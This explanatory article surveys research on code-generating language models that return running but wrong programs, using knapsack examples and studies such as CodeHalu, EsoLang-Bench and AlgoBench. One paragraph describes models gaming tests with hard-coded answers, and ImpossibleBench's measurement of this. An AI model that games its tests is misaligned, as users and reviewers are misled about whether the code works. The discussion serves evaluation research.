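# Confident semantic errors by code-generating models in unfamiliar algorithmic domains

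## What a confident semantic error in generated code is

A confident semantic error occurs when a language model returns a program that compiles and runs but computes something other than what the user asked for, while every sign of the model's confidence is high. These signs are the probabilities the model assigned to the pieces of the program, any claims it makes about its answer (such as "this returns the optimal value"), and the agreement among several attempts at the same task. Calibration is how well these signs match the share of answers that are correct. Confident semantic errors are a particular worry in unfamiliar domains, meaning languages, problem classes or fields that are rare in the training data or that need a different method from the common cases they resemble. A "code model" is any language model that people use to write programs, either alone or inside an agent that can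 also run commands and read the results.

### How a code model writes a program

A code model produces text in tokens, short strings such as `def`, `sort` or a closing bracket. From the prompt and everything generated so far, it computes a probability for each token in its vocabulary. A sampling step draws one token, appends it to the text, and the computation runs again. In the standard loop, as *The Alignment Problem in Constrained Code Generation* (2026) sets it out, this goes on until the draw yields an end marker or the budget of time or tokens runs out, and the text at that point is the program. The probability of a whole program is therefore a product of one-token probabilities:

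$$p(x_1,\dots,x_N)=p(x_1)\prod_{i=2}^{N}p(x_i\mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1})$$

Basic training raises the probability of the tokens that came next in the training text. Later stages may reward code that works, but the generation loop doesn't check the program, and a high product of token probabilities means only that the program is typical, not that it is correct. Most code models generate from left to right, but there are alternatives. *Stable-DiffCoder* (2026) belongs to a line of diffusion models for code, which researchers took up partly because token-by-token generation has no mechanism for planning a whole sequence.

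A setting called temperature controls how randomly the model picks each token. The model's raw score for each token, $z_i$, becomes a probability proportional to $\exp(z_i/\tau)$, so a low temperature $\tau$ concentrates the probability on the leading candidates and a high one spreads it out. At temperature 0, the model always picks the most probable token. At any higher setting, two runs on the same prompt can diverge at a single token and produce different algorithms.

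One attempt is thus a poor measure of what a model can do, and researchers usually report pass@k, the probability that at least one of k sampled programs passes the tests. The usual estimator comes from Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, the OpenAI paper that introduced the Codex model. For each problem they drew n samples (200 in their case), counted the c that passed, and computed

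$$\text{pass@}k=\mathbb{E}_{\text{problems}}\left[1-\frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}\right]$$

The fraction is the chance that k samples picked at random from the n all come from the n − c failures. With n = 10 and c = 3, pass@1 is 0.3 and pass@5 is 1 − 21/252, about 0.92. The formula assumes the n samples are independent draws for the same prompt. *Beyond Pass@k* (2026) criticises evaluations that break this assumption by using the number of test cases as n.

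Chen and colleagues describe pass@k as the best of k samples, picked by an oracle that already knows the tests. A user without such an oracle has to choose some other way, so a pass@5 of 0.92 does not mean that they get a working program 92% of the time. Their strongest model solved 37.7% of 164 short Python problems with one sample. With 100 samples per problem, it solved 77.5% when the tests were used to choose the sample, and 44.5% when the sample with the highest average log-probability was chosen. The model is old and the percentages are out of date, but the gap between the last two shows the difference between producing a correct program and knowing which one is correct. Passing also means only passing the available tests, which averaged 7.7 per problem in that benchmark.

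### The 0-1 knapsack, solved wrongly and rightly

The 0-1 knapsack problem asks for the most valuable set of items within a weight limit, where each item is either taken whole or left out. The tempting rule of ranking items by value per unit of weight and taking each one that still fits can miss the best set. In one example, the limit is 50 and the items, written as (value, weight), are (60, 10), (100, 20) and (120, 30). Their ratios are 6, 5 and 4, so the rule takes the first two items, which weigh 30 and are worth 160. That leaves 20 units of room, too little for the third item. The best set leaves out the top-ranked item and takes the other two, which together weigh 50 and are worth 220.

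The rule is not a silly one. *Dynamic Programming*, a Bowdoin College course handout that uses the same numbers, sets this version of the problem beside its close relative, the fractional knapsack, in which items may be cut up. There the ranking is optimal: two thirds of the third item fill the remaining space and bring the total to 240. Here is the greedy program for whole items:

```python
def knapsack_greedy(items, capacity):
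    """Return the maximum value that fits in the knapsack."""
    total = 0
    by_ratio = sorted(items, key=lambda it: it[0] / it[1], reverse=True)
    for value, weight in by_ratio:
        if weight <= capacity:
            total += value
            capacity -= weight
    return total
```

And the dynamic-programming one, which is correct for whole-number weights and capacities:

```python
def knapsack_dp(items, capacity):
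    """Return the maximum value that fits in the knapsack."""
    best = [0] * (capacity + 1)
    for value, weight in items:
        for c in range(capacity, weight - 1, -1):
            best[c] = max(best[c], value + best[c - weight])
    return best[capacity]
```

In the second program, `best[c]` holds the highest value reachable within capacity c using the items processed so far. For each new item, the program compares the value of leaving it out (the old `best[c]`) with the value of taking it (the item's value plus the best value for the remaining capacity, c − weight) and keeps the larger. The inner loop runs downwards so that no item is counted twice. After the first two items, `best[20]` is 100 and `best[50]` is 160. Taking the third item at capacity 50 gives 120 + `best[20]` = 220, which replaces 160. The greedy program never makes that comparison because it never reconsiders an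 item once taken. Making these comparisons takes time proportional to the number of items times the capacity.

The greedy program is not wrong everywhere, which is what makes it a good specimen:

| Capacity | Greedy program | Best possible |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 60 | 60 |
| 20 | 60 | 100 |
| 30 | 160 | 160 |
| 40 | 160 | 180 |
| 50 | 160 | 220 |
| 60 | 280 | 280 |

A benchmark that happened to test only capacities 10, 30 and 60 would count this program among the c correct samples.

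The two programs also show how much an early token can affect the rest of the code. Their docstrings are identical, but the first line of the body already favors one algorithm or the other. Once the text contains a sort by ratio, the model computes every later token from a prefix that looks like the start of a greedy solution, so it is likely to write the rest of one. *Introspective Uncertainty Estimation for LLM-Based Code Generation* (2026) calls the general pattern "hallucination snowballing", in which a model overcommits to an initial error and then makes further errors consistent with it. Many recent models generate reasoning before the code, which gives them a chance to drop a bad plan. But they generate the reasoning token by token too, and a wrong plan written there shapes the code that follows.

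### Three ways to fail, and which ones are visible

Small changes to the greedy program produce the other common failures. Removing the colon at the end of the `for` line causes a compile error, in the broad sense that includes syntax errors, and Python runs none of the file. Changing the sorting line to `items.sort_by_ratio()` causes a runtime error: the file loads, but execution stops with a message that identifies the line, because Python lists have no such method. Unchanged, the program returns 160 at capacity 50 and exits normally. This is wrong output, the only one of the three failures that produces no error message, and the returned value is a plausible number of the right type.

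The boundaries shift a little in practice. A Rust compiler rejects a call to a missing method, while Python raises an error only when it executes the call. A runtime error also doesn't appear until some input causes the faulty line to run. The greedy program has such an error, because it divides by zero when an item has weight zero, and none of the six capacities in the table would reveal it.

Compile errors have long been rare in generated code. In *CodeHalu*, Tian, Yan and colleagues (2024) checked 105,958 code samples from 16 models of that time and found that only nine of the models ever produced a syntax error, at an average rate of 0.0020. Because nearly all generated code parses, the fact that a program parses is weak evidence that it is correct.

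### What researchers mean by hallucination in code

Outside programming, a hallucination is usually a fluent statement that is false or unsupported. Researchers also use the word for code but don't agree on what it covers. Tian and colleagues define it broadly as code that is syntactically correct or even plausible but cannot execute as expected or fails to meet its requirements. They ran generated programs against test cases and sorted the failure patterns that recurred across models into four types. The examples in this table use the knapsack problem.

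| CodeHalu type | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Mapping | Confusion about data types, values or structures | Reading `items[3]` from a list of three items, whose last index is 2 |
| Naming | A reference to a variable, attribute or module that does not exist | Calling `items.sort_by_ratio()` |
| Resource | A misjudgement of memory, stack depth or numerical limits | A recursive solution that calls itself once per item and overflows the stack on a list of 50,000 |
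| Logic | A result that departs from the request, or output that loses its thread | The greedy program |

The first three types usually end in an error message. Logic hallucinations have two subtypes. One is breakdown, in which the output degenerates, for instance into near-identical functions repeated until the token limit. The other is deviation, in which the code may run without any error, as with the greedy program. Tian and colleagues evaluated 17 models, and logic hallucinations had the highest rate of any type in 16 of them. GPT-4 showed logic deviation on 86% of the samples in that category. The benchmark admitted only tasks on which models had often failed in that way, so the 86% is not a base rate.

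Other authors use "hallucination" more broadly. In *Hallucination by Code Generation LLMs*, Lee, Song and colleagues (2025) survey earlier taxonomies and merge them into one with four categories: syntactic, runtime, functional correctness and code quality. The first three correspond to the three outcomes above, and the fourth includes security holes and dead code, so the term covers any defect in model-written code.

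Researchers who define hallucination narrowly reserve the word for invention. *An Empirical Analysis of Static Analysis Methods for Detection and Mitigation* (2026) ties it to the "facts of the world", meaning existing libraries, their interfaces and any context the user supplied, and adds that not all errors are hallucinations. Dasu, Kundu and Tan (2026), in *Refusing the Impossible*, test for hallucination by asking whether a perfect debugger could fix the code without changing what it is grounded in. By this test, a quicksort with a wrong partition bound is an ordinary error, since the algorithm is real and only a boundary condition needs repair, but an import of `torchtext.secure_tokenizers` is a hallucination, since debugging cannot create a module that doesn't exist. Rahman and Kundu (2024), in *Code Hallucination*, argue that even correct code can contain a hallucination. In their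 example, a user asks for a breadth-first search with a queue, and the model returns a working program built on arrays, along with the claim that it used a queue.

*A Systematic Literature Review of Code Hallucinations in LLMs* (Gao et al., 2025) defines hallucination by its reliance on fabricated or unsupported elements, "unlike a generation error". Yet its categories include a bubble sort delivered in place of a merge sort, which does not fit the definition because the program fabricates nothing.

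The greedy knapsack function returns 160 in every case, but whether it counts as a hallucination depends on the definition. By the wide definition, it is a logic hallucination. By the debugger test, it seems to be an ordinary error, because the problem is solvable and the right algorithm exists, though replacing the whole algorithm is more than debugging usually involves. If the code also had a comment saying that sorting by ratio guarantees the optimum, Dasu and colleagues would class it as a hallucination, because the program would then make a claim that cannot be true. "Semantic error" is the safer term because it refers only to what the program computes. However, Dasu and colleagues use "semantic" for code that calls something nonexistent and "factual" for code that could run but contains a false claim.

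### Neighbouring failures

A misread request can look exactly like a semantic error. If a user asks for "the most value that fits in 50 kilos" without saying whether the goods can be divided, a program that returns 240 by dividing them is right for flour but wrong for furniture. The fault is in the request, and a clarifying question would remove it. In a semantic error, the request is clear, for example that each item must be taken whole or not at all, and the program still gets it wrong. Real requests often fall between these cases, so whether a mistake counts as a semantic error depends on how much a competent reader would take as given.

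Code written deliberately to game its tests also passes them and fails elsewhere, so on an ordinary task someone has to read the code to tell gaming from a confident semantic error. A line such as `if capacity == 50: return 220` is useful only for passing a test, whereas the greedy program contains no reference to any test. ImpossibleBench, a benchmark that Dasu and colleagues describe, tests for gaming by making the specification conflict with the tests and measuring whether agents exploit the tests.

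The programmer Simon Willison argues in *Hallucinations in code are the least dangerous form of LLM mistakes* (2025) that the real risk in generated code comes from mistakes that neither the compiler nor the interpreter catches. Reviewers can miss these mistakes because good variable names and convincing comments make them less careful. Invented packages and functions get the most complaints, but he considers them less dangerous because an invented method produces an error as soon as someone runs the code. The user can then fix it or paste the error message back to the model, and agents that execute their own code will often repair it unprompted. Errors in prose get no such automatic check.

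The argument holds up well for invented functions but needs an exception for invented packages. An attacker can register a name that models tend to make up (slopsquatting), and then the installation succeeds and runs the attacker's code. Dasu and colleagues gave 17 open-weight models 270 requests that cannot be satisfied, and the models treated nonexistent packages for npm, the JavaScript registry, as real on 94% of the prompts that named one. In 18% of the hallucinations about nonexistent packages and features, the model attached the fictional name to ordinary working code, which left no error for the interpreter to catch. Across all the hallucinations in the study, 43% would compile and run, and about two thirds came with no caveat, though human labellers agreed with the automated judge about caveats only 67% of the time. These rates are for impossible requests; on matched tasks that did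 have a solution, 5% of responses were hallucinations.

Willison's remedy is to run the code oneself and watch it work. Whether this reveals the error in the greedy knapsack program depends on the input. At capacity 30 the program correctly prints 160. At capacity 50 it prints 160 again, which only someone who already knows that the answer should be 220 would recognize as wrong.

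## What makes a domain unfamiliar to a model

A task can be unfamiliar to a model without being obscure. The greedy knapsack program is written in Python, a language that code models handle very well, and many algorithms courses cover knapsack problems. At least three things can make a task unfamiliar. The programming language may be rare, so the training data contained few examples of its grammar and idioms. The problem may look like a common one but need a different algorithm, as the 0-1 knapsack problem looks like the fractional version. Or the program may belong to a field, such as quantum computing or numerical physics, whose rules the language's syntax doesn't express.

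A compiler or interpreter checks grammar, so it catches many of the mistakes a model makes in a rare language. It doesn't check whether the algorithm suits the problem or whether the physics is right.

### Estimating what a model has seen

The developers of closed models don't publish their training data, so researchers estimate how much code in a given language it contains, usually from the number of repositories on GitHub. Giagnorio, Martin-Lopez and Bavota (2026), in *No Resource, No Benchmarks, No Problem?*, counted 21.5 million repositories for Python in July 2025, 981,000 for R, 22,200 for Racket, 2,900 for Gleam and 400 for MoonBit. They also relied on release dates. Gleam reached version 1 in March 2024 and MoonBit's compiler came out that December, both after the training data of OpenAI's GPT-4o ends.

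Both proxies are rough. Sharma and Chopra (2026), in *EsoLang-Bench*, counted repositories by topic tag and got 684,596 for Python, about a thirtieth of the other figure, because tagging is optional. They argue that the ratios between languages are still accurate, since tags undercount every language. That is true only if tags undercount each language by the same proportion, and hobbyists who write in a joke language may well tag their repositories more diligently than companies do.

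A recent date shows that a piece of code is new, but not that its domain is unfamiliar to a model. *Beyond Synthetic Benchmarks* (2025) compared seven models on classes from real projects, written before and after the models' training cutoffs, and found no significant difference for six of them. New code in a common style seems to be familiar enough. The study couldn't rule out that the closed models' later training had included the newer classes.

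How unfamiliar a language is also depends on the model, which a count of repositories doesn't capture. *Bridging the Knowledge Void* (Shen, Cheng et al., 2026) tested three models on Cangjie, a Huawei language first released in June 2024. Without documentation, DeepSeek-V3.2 solved 3% of the function-writing tasks and Qwen3-Max 8%, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 45%.

Unfamiliarity also depends on the task. *LLM-Based FORM Code Generation with Verification-Driven Fine-Tuning* (2026) examines FORM, a language for symbolic mathematics. On 100 tasks that depend on FORM's own idioms, no model of any size wrote a syntactically valid program without documentation. On 32 self-contained tasks closer to ordinary symbolic programming, the best model completed 47%.

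### EsoLang-Bench

The starkest measurements come from esoteric languages, which hobbyists design as puzzles or jokes. Sharma and Chopra's benchmark uses five of them. Brainfuck has eight one-character commands for moving along a tape of memory cells and changing them. A Befunge-98 program is a two-dimensional grid, and execution can move through it in four directions. In Whitespace, only spaces, tabs and line breaks have meaning. Unlambda has functions but no variables, and a Shakespeare program is written as a play, with the arithmetic expressed in the dialogue. All five are Turing-complete, meaning they can express any algorithm that Python can.

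The benchmark has 80 problems in four tiers of 20, from adding two integers to counting the inversions in a list. Each problem has six tests, and a program counts as correct only if its output matches the expected output byte for byte on all six. The five models, released between April 2025 and March 2026, were OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and o4-mini, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, Alibaba's Qwen3-235B and Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. Every prompt included documentation for the language. One of the five prompting strategies added nothing else, and another added three solved examples. The other three had the model revise its program for up to five rounds based on the interpreter's output, which it received directly or through a second model's critique.

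GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro solved all 80 problems in both Python and JavaScript. In the esoteric languages, no model exceeded 11.2% under any strategy, although agents that can experiment freely with an interpreter score far higher. These figures come from the paper's current version and differ from those in the original, which appeared in March 2026.

| Language | Tagged repositories | Best score | Usual failure of GPT-5.4 |
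|---|---|---|---|
| Python | 684,596 | 100% | none |
| Brainfuck | 2,028 | 6.2% | Runs, wrong output |
| Whitespace | 125 | 0% | Does not parse |
| Befunge-98 | 86 | 11.2% | Runs, wrong output |
| Unlambda | 25 | 1.2% | Does not parse |
| Shakespeare | 11 | 2.5% | Does not parse |

The models solved problems only in the easiest tier. No model wrote a working factorial or Caesar cipher in any of the five languages. Drawing eight samples per problem instead of one raised GPT-5.4's Befunge-98 score only from 5.0% to 8.8%, so bad luck in sampling doesn't explain the gap.

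The three solved examples added an average of 0.8 percentage points, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. The main text says that the examples reveal no solutions to evaluated problems, but an appendix lists them as problems from the benchmark's own easy tier. If the appendix is right, a model could have scored 3 out of 80, or 3.8%, by copying them, yet every model scored zero in Whitespace. Either the models couldn't reproduce a program in their prompt or the description of the set-up is wrong somewhere.

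### Two ways to fail in a rare language

Sharma and Chopra sorted GPT-5.4's failures when it was given only documentation, and found that the type of failure differed by language. In Whitespace, Unlambda and Shakespeare, 70–100% of attempts failed before the program started. The Whitespace programs contained visible characters, often a line of English or the marks that set off a code block, and the Shakespeare plays had characters speak before the script had introduced them. In Brainfuck and Befunge-98, compile errors were 15–20% and logic errors 35–60%. The code in these two languages usually parsed but computed the wrong thing because of mistakes such as moving the Brainfuck pointer one cell too far.

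One of the paper's Brainfuck examples shows what such an error looks like. The task is to read two integers and print their sum, and a model's first attempt was `,>,[<+>-]<.`. This program reads a character, moves one cell to the right, reads another, adds the second to the first and prints the result. It has the shape of an addition program. But on the input `5 7` the second character is the space, and Brainfuck adds character codes, so the program computes 53 + 32 = 85 and prints the letter U. (The paper's transcript shows a different byte, which these instructions can't produce.)

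The paper interprets the two regimes as stages of exposure. A model with very little training data in a language doesn't learn the grammar, while one with somewhat more learns the grammar but still mistranslates the algorithm. If that is right, partial familiarity is riskier for users, because the interpreter rejects ungrammatical code but runs grammatical code that implements the wrong algorithm.

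The idea is more convincing than this evidence for it. The repository counts don't match the regimes, since Whitespace has more tagged repositories than Befunge-98. Parsers also differ in strictness. Brainfuck ignores every character that isn't a command and requires only balanced brackets, so a low compile-error rate there is weak evidence of what a model has learned. According to the paper, Whitespace also ignores visible characters, but the benchmark's interpreter rejects them. A more lenient interpreter would have let some of the rejected programs start, but it would also have executed the spaces in any English preamble as instructions, and most of the programs would presumably have failed later and less visibly.

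### Rare, or hard by design?

One objection is that these languages are difficult on purpose, so low scores in them may have little to do with rarity. Sharma and Chopra give this objection some support in their description of the dataset, where they call exotic syntax a more important source of difficulty than scarce training data.

They reply in an appendix that difficulty alone doesn't produce such a collapse. AI systems have reached medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad and improved on long-standing results in mathematics. Models stay accurate in less common mainstream languages such as Rust. When researchers made a symbolic task deeper step by step, accuracy declined gradually instead of dropping to zero.

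Most of this answers the objection that the 80 problems are too hard, but the Python scores had already shown that they are easy for these models. Olympiad medals don't show whether Brainfuck is a hard language to write. Rust is neither very rare nor deliberately difficult, so it can't separate the effects of rarity and difficulty. The paper acknowledges that a causal claim would need a controlled experiment, for example one that uses an invented mini-language with syntax of matched complexity and varies how much of it models see in training.

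Giagnorio and colleagues come closer to that experiment, because Gleam and MoonBit are rare but have ordinary syntax. They translated the same 227 hard problems into nine languages and gave them to four models, without documentation. The models solved 59–89% in Python and Java, 27–84% in languages such as Lua and Racket, and 0–1% in Gleam and MoonBit. Training models further on the little public code that exists in Gleam and MoonBit raised the score to about 15%, and a variant that also restored the models' ability to follow instructions scored above 25%. Scores rose with exposure while the syntax stayed the same. The models are old (GPT-4o and o3-mini are among them), but the comparison shows that rarity can cause near-total failure even in a language with ordinary syntax.

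### Learning a language from its documentation

Exotic design probably matters more once the model has documentation. The EsoLang-Bench models had it and still failed almost everywhere. In Cangjie, whose syntax is conventional, documentation helps a great deal. When Shen and colleagues let models search the official documentation before answering, Qwen3-Max went from solving 8% of function-writing tasks to 46% with one search and 53% with up to five.

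They then built an agent that could also browse the manual by chapter, look up types, run code fragments and submit candidate solutions to a set of public tests, for up to 15 turns. Qwen3-Max reached 74% on separate hidden tests. Without the tools for running and submitting code, it scored 54%, hardly better than with repeated searching, so better ways of reading the manual added little on their own.

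Examples also help more when the new language resembles a familiar one. *In-Context Learning for Esoteric Programming Languages* reports that adding hand-checked solutions to the prompt raised accuracy in Pyth from 17% to 31%. Sharma and Chopra, whose own gain was 0.8 points, attribute the difference to Pyth's similarity to Python, which gives the model something to build on.

The Cangjie results also offer a second, cleaner look at partial familiarity, because Shen and colleagues report both how many programs compiled and how many were correct. These are DeepSeek-V3.2's results when translating Java programs into Cangjie:

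| Help available | Compiled | Correct | Compiled but failed the tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| One search | 30.9% | 29.1% | 1.8% |
| Up to five searches | 50.9% | 41.2% | 9.7% |
| Agent | 77.6% | 64.2% | 13.3% |

The last column is the difference between the two before it and includes programs that crashed as well as those that printed wrong output. The help was clearly useful, since correct programs rose from none to nearly two thirds. But a user who treated compilation as a sign of success could not have been misled at the start, and by the end would have been wrong about one in six of the programs that compiled.

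### Rules that the syntax does not show

In quantum computing, the programming language can be entirely familiar. Many quantum programs are Python scripts that call a library such as IBM's Qiskit to apply operations, called gates, to quantum bits, or qubits. In Qiskit, `qc.h(0)` followed by `qc.cx(0, 1)` links two qubits so that measuring them always gives two matching values. If the second call is `qc.cx(1, 0)` instead, the code is still valid and the program still prints a table of measurement counts, but the second qubit always reads 0 while the first is random.

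Baresi, Bianculli and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Solve Science or Just Write Code?*, measured how often this happens in scientific work. They asked five models to write quantum solvers for five families of problems, mostly calculations of a physical system's energy or how it changes over time. A solver counted as correct if its numerical result matched that of a trusted conventional program within a tolerance. After a failure, the model saw the output and could try again, up to a total of ten turns. GPT-5.2 performed best.

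| Problem family | Correct at first attempt, all models | GPT-5.2's failed attempts | Its most common failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Magnetic spins (Ising model) | 29.5% | 45 | Wrong number, 37.8% |
| Dividing a graph (MaxCut) | 25.3% | 42 | Wrong number, 52.4% |
| Hydrogen molecule | 12.8% | 43 | Wrong number, 90.7% |
| Particles and fields (Schwinger model) | 0.5% | 670 | Wrong number, 71.3% |
| Interacting electrons (Fermi-Hubbard model) | 0% | 762 | Timeout, 74.5% |

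Weaker models more often failed in obvious ways. On the Schwinger model, 93% of DeepSeek-V3.2's failures were invalid code, mostly because it mixed explanations into the program, and only 0.4% were wrong numerical results. Baresi and colleagues conclude that errors shift from syntax and integration towards semantics and numerical accuracy as models improve.

Those percentages are shares of failures, however, and the totals vary greatly. On the hydrogen molecule, GPT-5.2's 90.7% amounts to 39 wrong numbers, compared with roughly 620 from Qwen3-Coder-480B. On the Schwinger model, GPT-5.2 produced nearly 480 wrong numbers, more than any other model and far more than DeepSeek's three or so. A stronger model can therefore produce fewer silent errors on a problem it is able to handle, but more on a problem slightly too hard for it.

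Song, Zhou and colleagues (2026) claim in *Position*, a position paper for the machine-learning conference ICML, that larger models grow more confident in physically invalid quantum programs. They trace this to the training data. Bugs in ordinary software tend to surface because people run it, test it and complain. Public quantum code gets much less of this correction, and a running quantum program is hard to inspect because measurement destroys the state. Training pulls a model towards the distribution of public code, $p_{\text{train}}$, rather than that of valid circuits, $p_{\text{valid}}$. On this view, a larger model imitates the flawed code more faithfully.

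They also give familiarity something like a formula. The probability that a sampled circuit on $n$ qubits comes within a tolerance $\varepsilon$ of the target operation $U$, given that it respects the hardware's rules, satisfies

$$P\big(\lVert U(x)-U\rVert\le\varepsilon\big)\le C_\theta\,e^{-\gamma n}$$

Here $x$ is the circuit, $\gamma$ is a rate that depends on its depth and the tolerance, and $C_\theta$ measures how far the model's choices depart from uniform guessing. For textbook circuits the model has memorised, $C_\theta$ can be large enough to cancel the exponential decay. Much of the argument depends on the assumption that $C_\theta$ grows only polynomially with $n$ for unfamiliar targets. $C_\theta$ would also be large for a model that had learned to construct circuits and not only to recall them.

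Structure in a problem seems to help a current model. In *Programming Quantum Circuit Parameters with Large Language Models* (2026), GPT-6 Astra proposed promising settings for circuits that represent molecules and other structured systems, but it didn't consistently beat a standard optimiser for general systems. The model was choosing numbers for circuits, which is a different task from writing programs.

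The evidence that models become more confident in their errors as they grow is thin. Song and colleagues call this a hypothesis when they develop it but state it as fact in their rebuttals, and they run no experiment of their own. Their theoretical argument also has a gap, because a model that imitated flawed code perfectly would give invalid programs only the probability they have in that code. Greater size might then stop reducing errors, but it wouldn't by itself raise the model's confidence in them.

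*Data Verification is the Future of Quantum Computing Copilots* (Song, Bi and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier experiment as empirical support. Each of 34 models answered 70,000 multiple-choice questions, which asked it to pick, from four circuits for adding numbers, the one that needed the fewest resources. The best accuracy was 79%, which the position paper presents as a ceiling for models trained without verified data. But the experiment's write-up credits the top scores to models "with verification knowledge", without showing that anyone had trained them on verified circuits. All four options were valid, so no model could choose an invalid circuit. The confidence analysis covers only the probability assigned to the correct answer, and the GPT-OSS family, which includes the largest model in the test, did better on this measure than the smaller Gemma 3 models.

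Other work casts doubt on a fixed ceiling, at least for small circuits. *When Close Enough Is Not Enough* (2026) found that 2.5 times as much training data nearly doubled the share of circuits that matched their target exactly. *Aligning Quantum Operators with Large Language Models* (2026) increased the training set from 145,000 circuits to 9.2 million and more than tripled the success rate, with no sign yet of levelling off. Both results come from adding data rather than enlarging the model, so they don't directly test the claim about confidence.

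## How a familiar algorithm is applied where it does not hold

Template reuse means solving a problem with the algorithm for a similar, more familiar one. Requests for the 0-1 and fractional knapsack problems are worded almost identically. Only one short condition in the 0-1 version, that items cannot be divided, rules out sorting them by value-to-weight ratio. To answer correctly, a model has to prioritize that condition over the rest of the request.

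Bayes' rule gives a rough idea of how much weight. Call the surface of the request (its vocabulary, layout and examples) $s$ and the unusual condition $c$. The odds that the problem needs the new algorithm and not the old one are

$$\frac{P(\text{new}\mid s,c)}{P(\text{old}\mid s,c)}=\frac{P(\text{new}\mid s)}{P(\text{old}\mid s)}\times\frac{P(c\mid \text{new},s)}{P(c\mid \text{old},s)}$$

Suppose that, among problems that look alike, 50 need the familiar algorithm for every one that needs a new one. A condition that points to the new algorithm must then be more than 50 times as common in the problems that need it as in the others before the new algorithm is more likely to be correct. A model doesn't carry out this calculation, but training it to predict text rewards output that follows similar odds. If the condition hardly ever appears in the training data, the model has little chance to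 learn that it favors the new algorithm.

The 0-1 knapsack problem is a poor test of whether a model misapplies a familiar algorithm, because it is a textbook problem with many published correct solutions. A good test needs problems that look familiar but have unfamiliar solutions.

### AlgoBench

Song, Cai and Zhao (2026), in *ALGOBENCH*, made such problems by altering existing ones. They collected 300 problems with known solutions from programming-contest sites and applied ten kinds of change, three of which appear here:

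| Change | Original problem | Altered problem | Old algorithm | Algorithm now needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Larger input | Up to 2,000 items | Up to 200,000 items | One whose time grows as n² | One whose time grows as n log n |
| Added updates | Sum ranges of a fixed array | Add to ranges and report their maximum | Running totals | A tree that stores pending updates |
| Greedy trap | Pick as many non-overlapping intervals as possible | The same, with a cap on switches between types of interval | Take whichever interval ends first | Dynamic programming |

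A language model drafted the altered problems, and each had to pass four checks. The original solution had to fail, either by giving a wrong answer or by exceeding the time or memory limit. A new reference solution had to agree with a slow brute-force program on at least 1,000 small random inputs. The wording had to differ enough from the original, and the reference solution had to meet its time and memory targets. Of 1,212 candidates, 598 passed. The first check removed the most. The original solution would still have worked on 38.7% of the problems without this check, compared with 3.2% with it, although a strict check should have brought the figure to zero.

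The benchmark measures template reuse with TrapRate, the share of incorrect submissions that reuse the source algorithm. Software identifies these submissions by the source algorithm's characteristic structure, the absence of the required structure, and failure on tests that target the source algorithm.

When the prompt asked for code and no explanation, GPT-5.4 solved 92.3% of the original problems on the first attempt and 55.8% of the altered ones. Claude Opus 4.5 solved 86.5% and 56.5%. Prompting the models to reason step by step before writing code raised their scores on the altered problems to 69.9% and 74.1%, respectively. The paper doesn't report whether either model's built-in reasoning mode was on.

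Without the reasoning prompt, TrapRate was 19.2% for GPT-5.4 and 12.8% for Claude Opus 4.5, so by this measure most of their errors were of some other kind. Song and colleagues sorted 400 failed submissions from an older model, GPT-4o, by hand. Of these, 42.3% used the source algorithm, passed the public examples and failed the hidden tests. Another 21.8% took a relevant approach but were too slow, which is not strictly a semantic error because the program would eventually return the right answer. Only 9.0% failed because of ordinary implementation bugs.

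### The greedy knapsack that passed

One of the altered problems, GT003, is a 0-1 knapsack problem. The submitted programs used the greedy ratio rule and passed the functional tests in every sampled run, so GT003 counts as solved. The error appeared only in a separate check of which algorithm the code used, where every submission scored zero. TrapRate does not capture the error because it measures reuse only among submissions that failed.

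This result is hard to reconcile with the first gate, which should admit a problem only if the old solution fails on it. Perhaps the greedy rule was not the source solution, or GT003 is one of the 3.2% admitted by mistake. The tests used for scoring may instead have been weaker than those used at the gate. The paper gives some support to this last explanation, since it reports that the greedy rule looks plausible on public tests but is invalid on the trap cases generated for the problem.

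GT003 also affects how to read other scores. GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash each scored 33.3% on a set of three greedy-trap problems. GT003 was the only one they passed, and they passed it with the wrong algorithm.

### What a retrieved example does

Some coding tools search for similar solved problems and add them to the prompt. At worst, the search returns the problem whose solution no longer works. Song and colleagues tested this case by giving models the source problem and its old solution, warning them not to copy it and asking them to check whether it still applied. GPT-5.4's TrapRate rose from 19.2% to 27.5%, and the researchers concluded that retrieval can anchor a model to the old algorithm.

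However, TrapRate is a share of errors, and GPT-5.4's error rate fell from 44.2% of submissions without the example to 29.3% with it. As a share of all submissions, reuse was 8.5% (0.442 × 0.192) without the example and 8.1% (0.293 × 0.275) with it. The example reduced other errors but left reuse almost unchanged. The last column below gives this share for all seven models, first without the example and then with it.

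| Model | Incorrect submissions | TrapRate | Reuse as a share of all submissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 44.2% → 29.3% | 19.2% → 27.5% | 8.5% → 8.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 43.5% → 27.9% | 12.8% → 17.7% | 5.6% → 4.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 55.0% → 36.4% | 3.6% → 30.0% | 2.0% → 10.9% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 27.3% → 45.5% | 0% → 9.1% | 0% → 4.1% |
| GPT-4o | 50.0% → 36.4% | 19.7% → 18.2% | 9.9% → 6.6% |
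| GPT-4o-mini | 55.7% → 36.4% | 18.2% → 15.2% | 10.1% → 5.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 44.2% → 36.4% | 22.7% → 12.1% | 10.0% → 4.4% |

Anchoring appears in Gemini 2.5 Flash and Llama 3.3, where reuse rose, but six of the seven models solved more problems with the outdated example than without it.

### Numbers that disagree

These calculations assume that the published TrapRates are shares of failures, as defined, but some seem not to be. GPT-4o's rate is 19.7% in the main results, but the manual count found the old solution in 42.3% of its failures, and a breakdown by type of change averages 40.0%. If the 19.7% is instead a share of all submissions, half of which failed, it corresponds to 39.4% of failures, which is close to the other two figures.

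On that reading, GPT-5.4's reuse rose with the example, from 19.2% to 27.5% of all submissions. But old solutions would then make up 94% of its remaining errors, which seems too high. The paper may have used different denominators in different places. Gemini 2.5 Flash's reuse rises on either reading, but the result for GPT-5.4 depends on which one is right.

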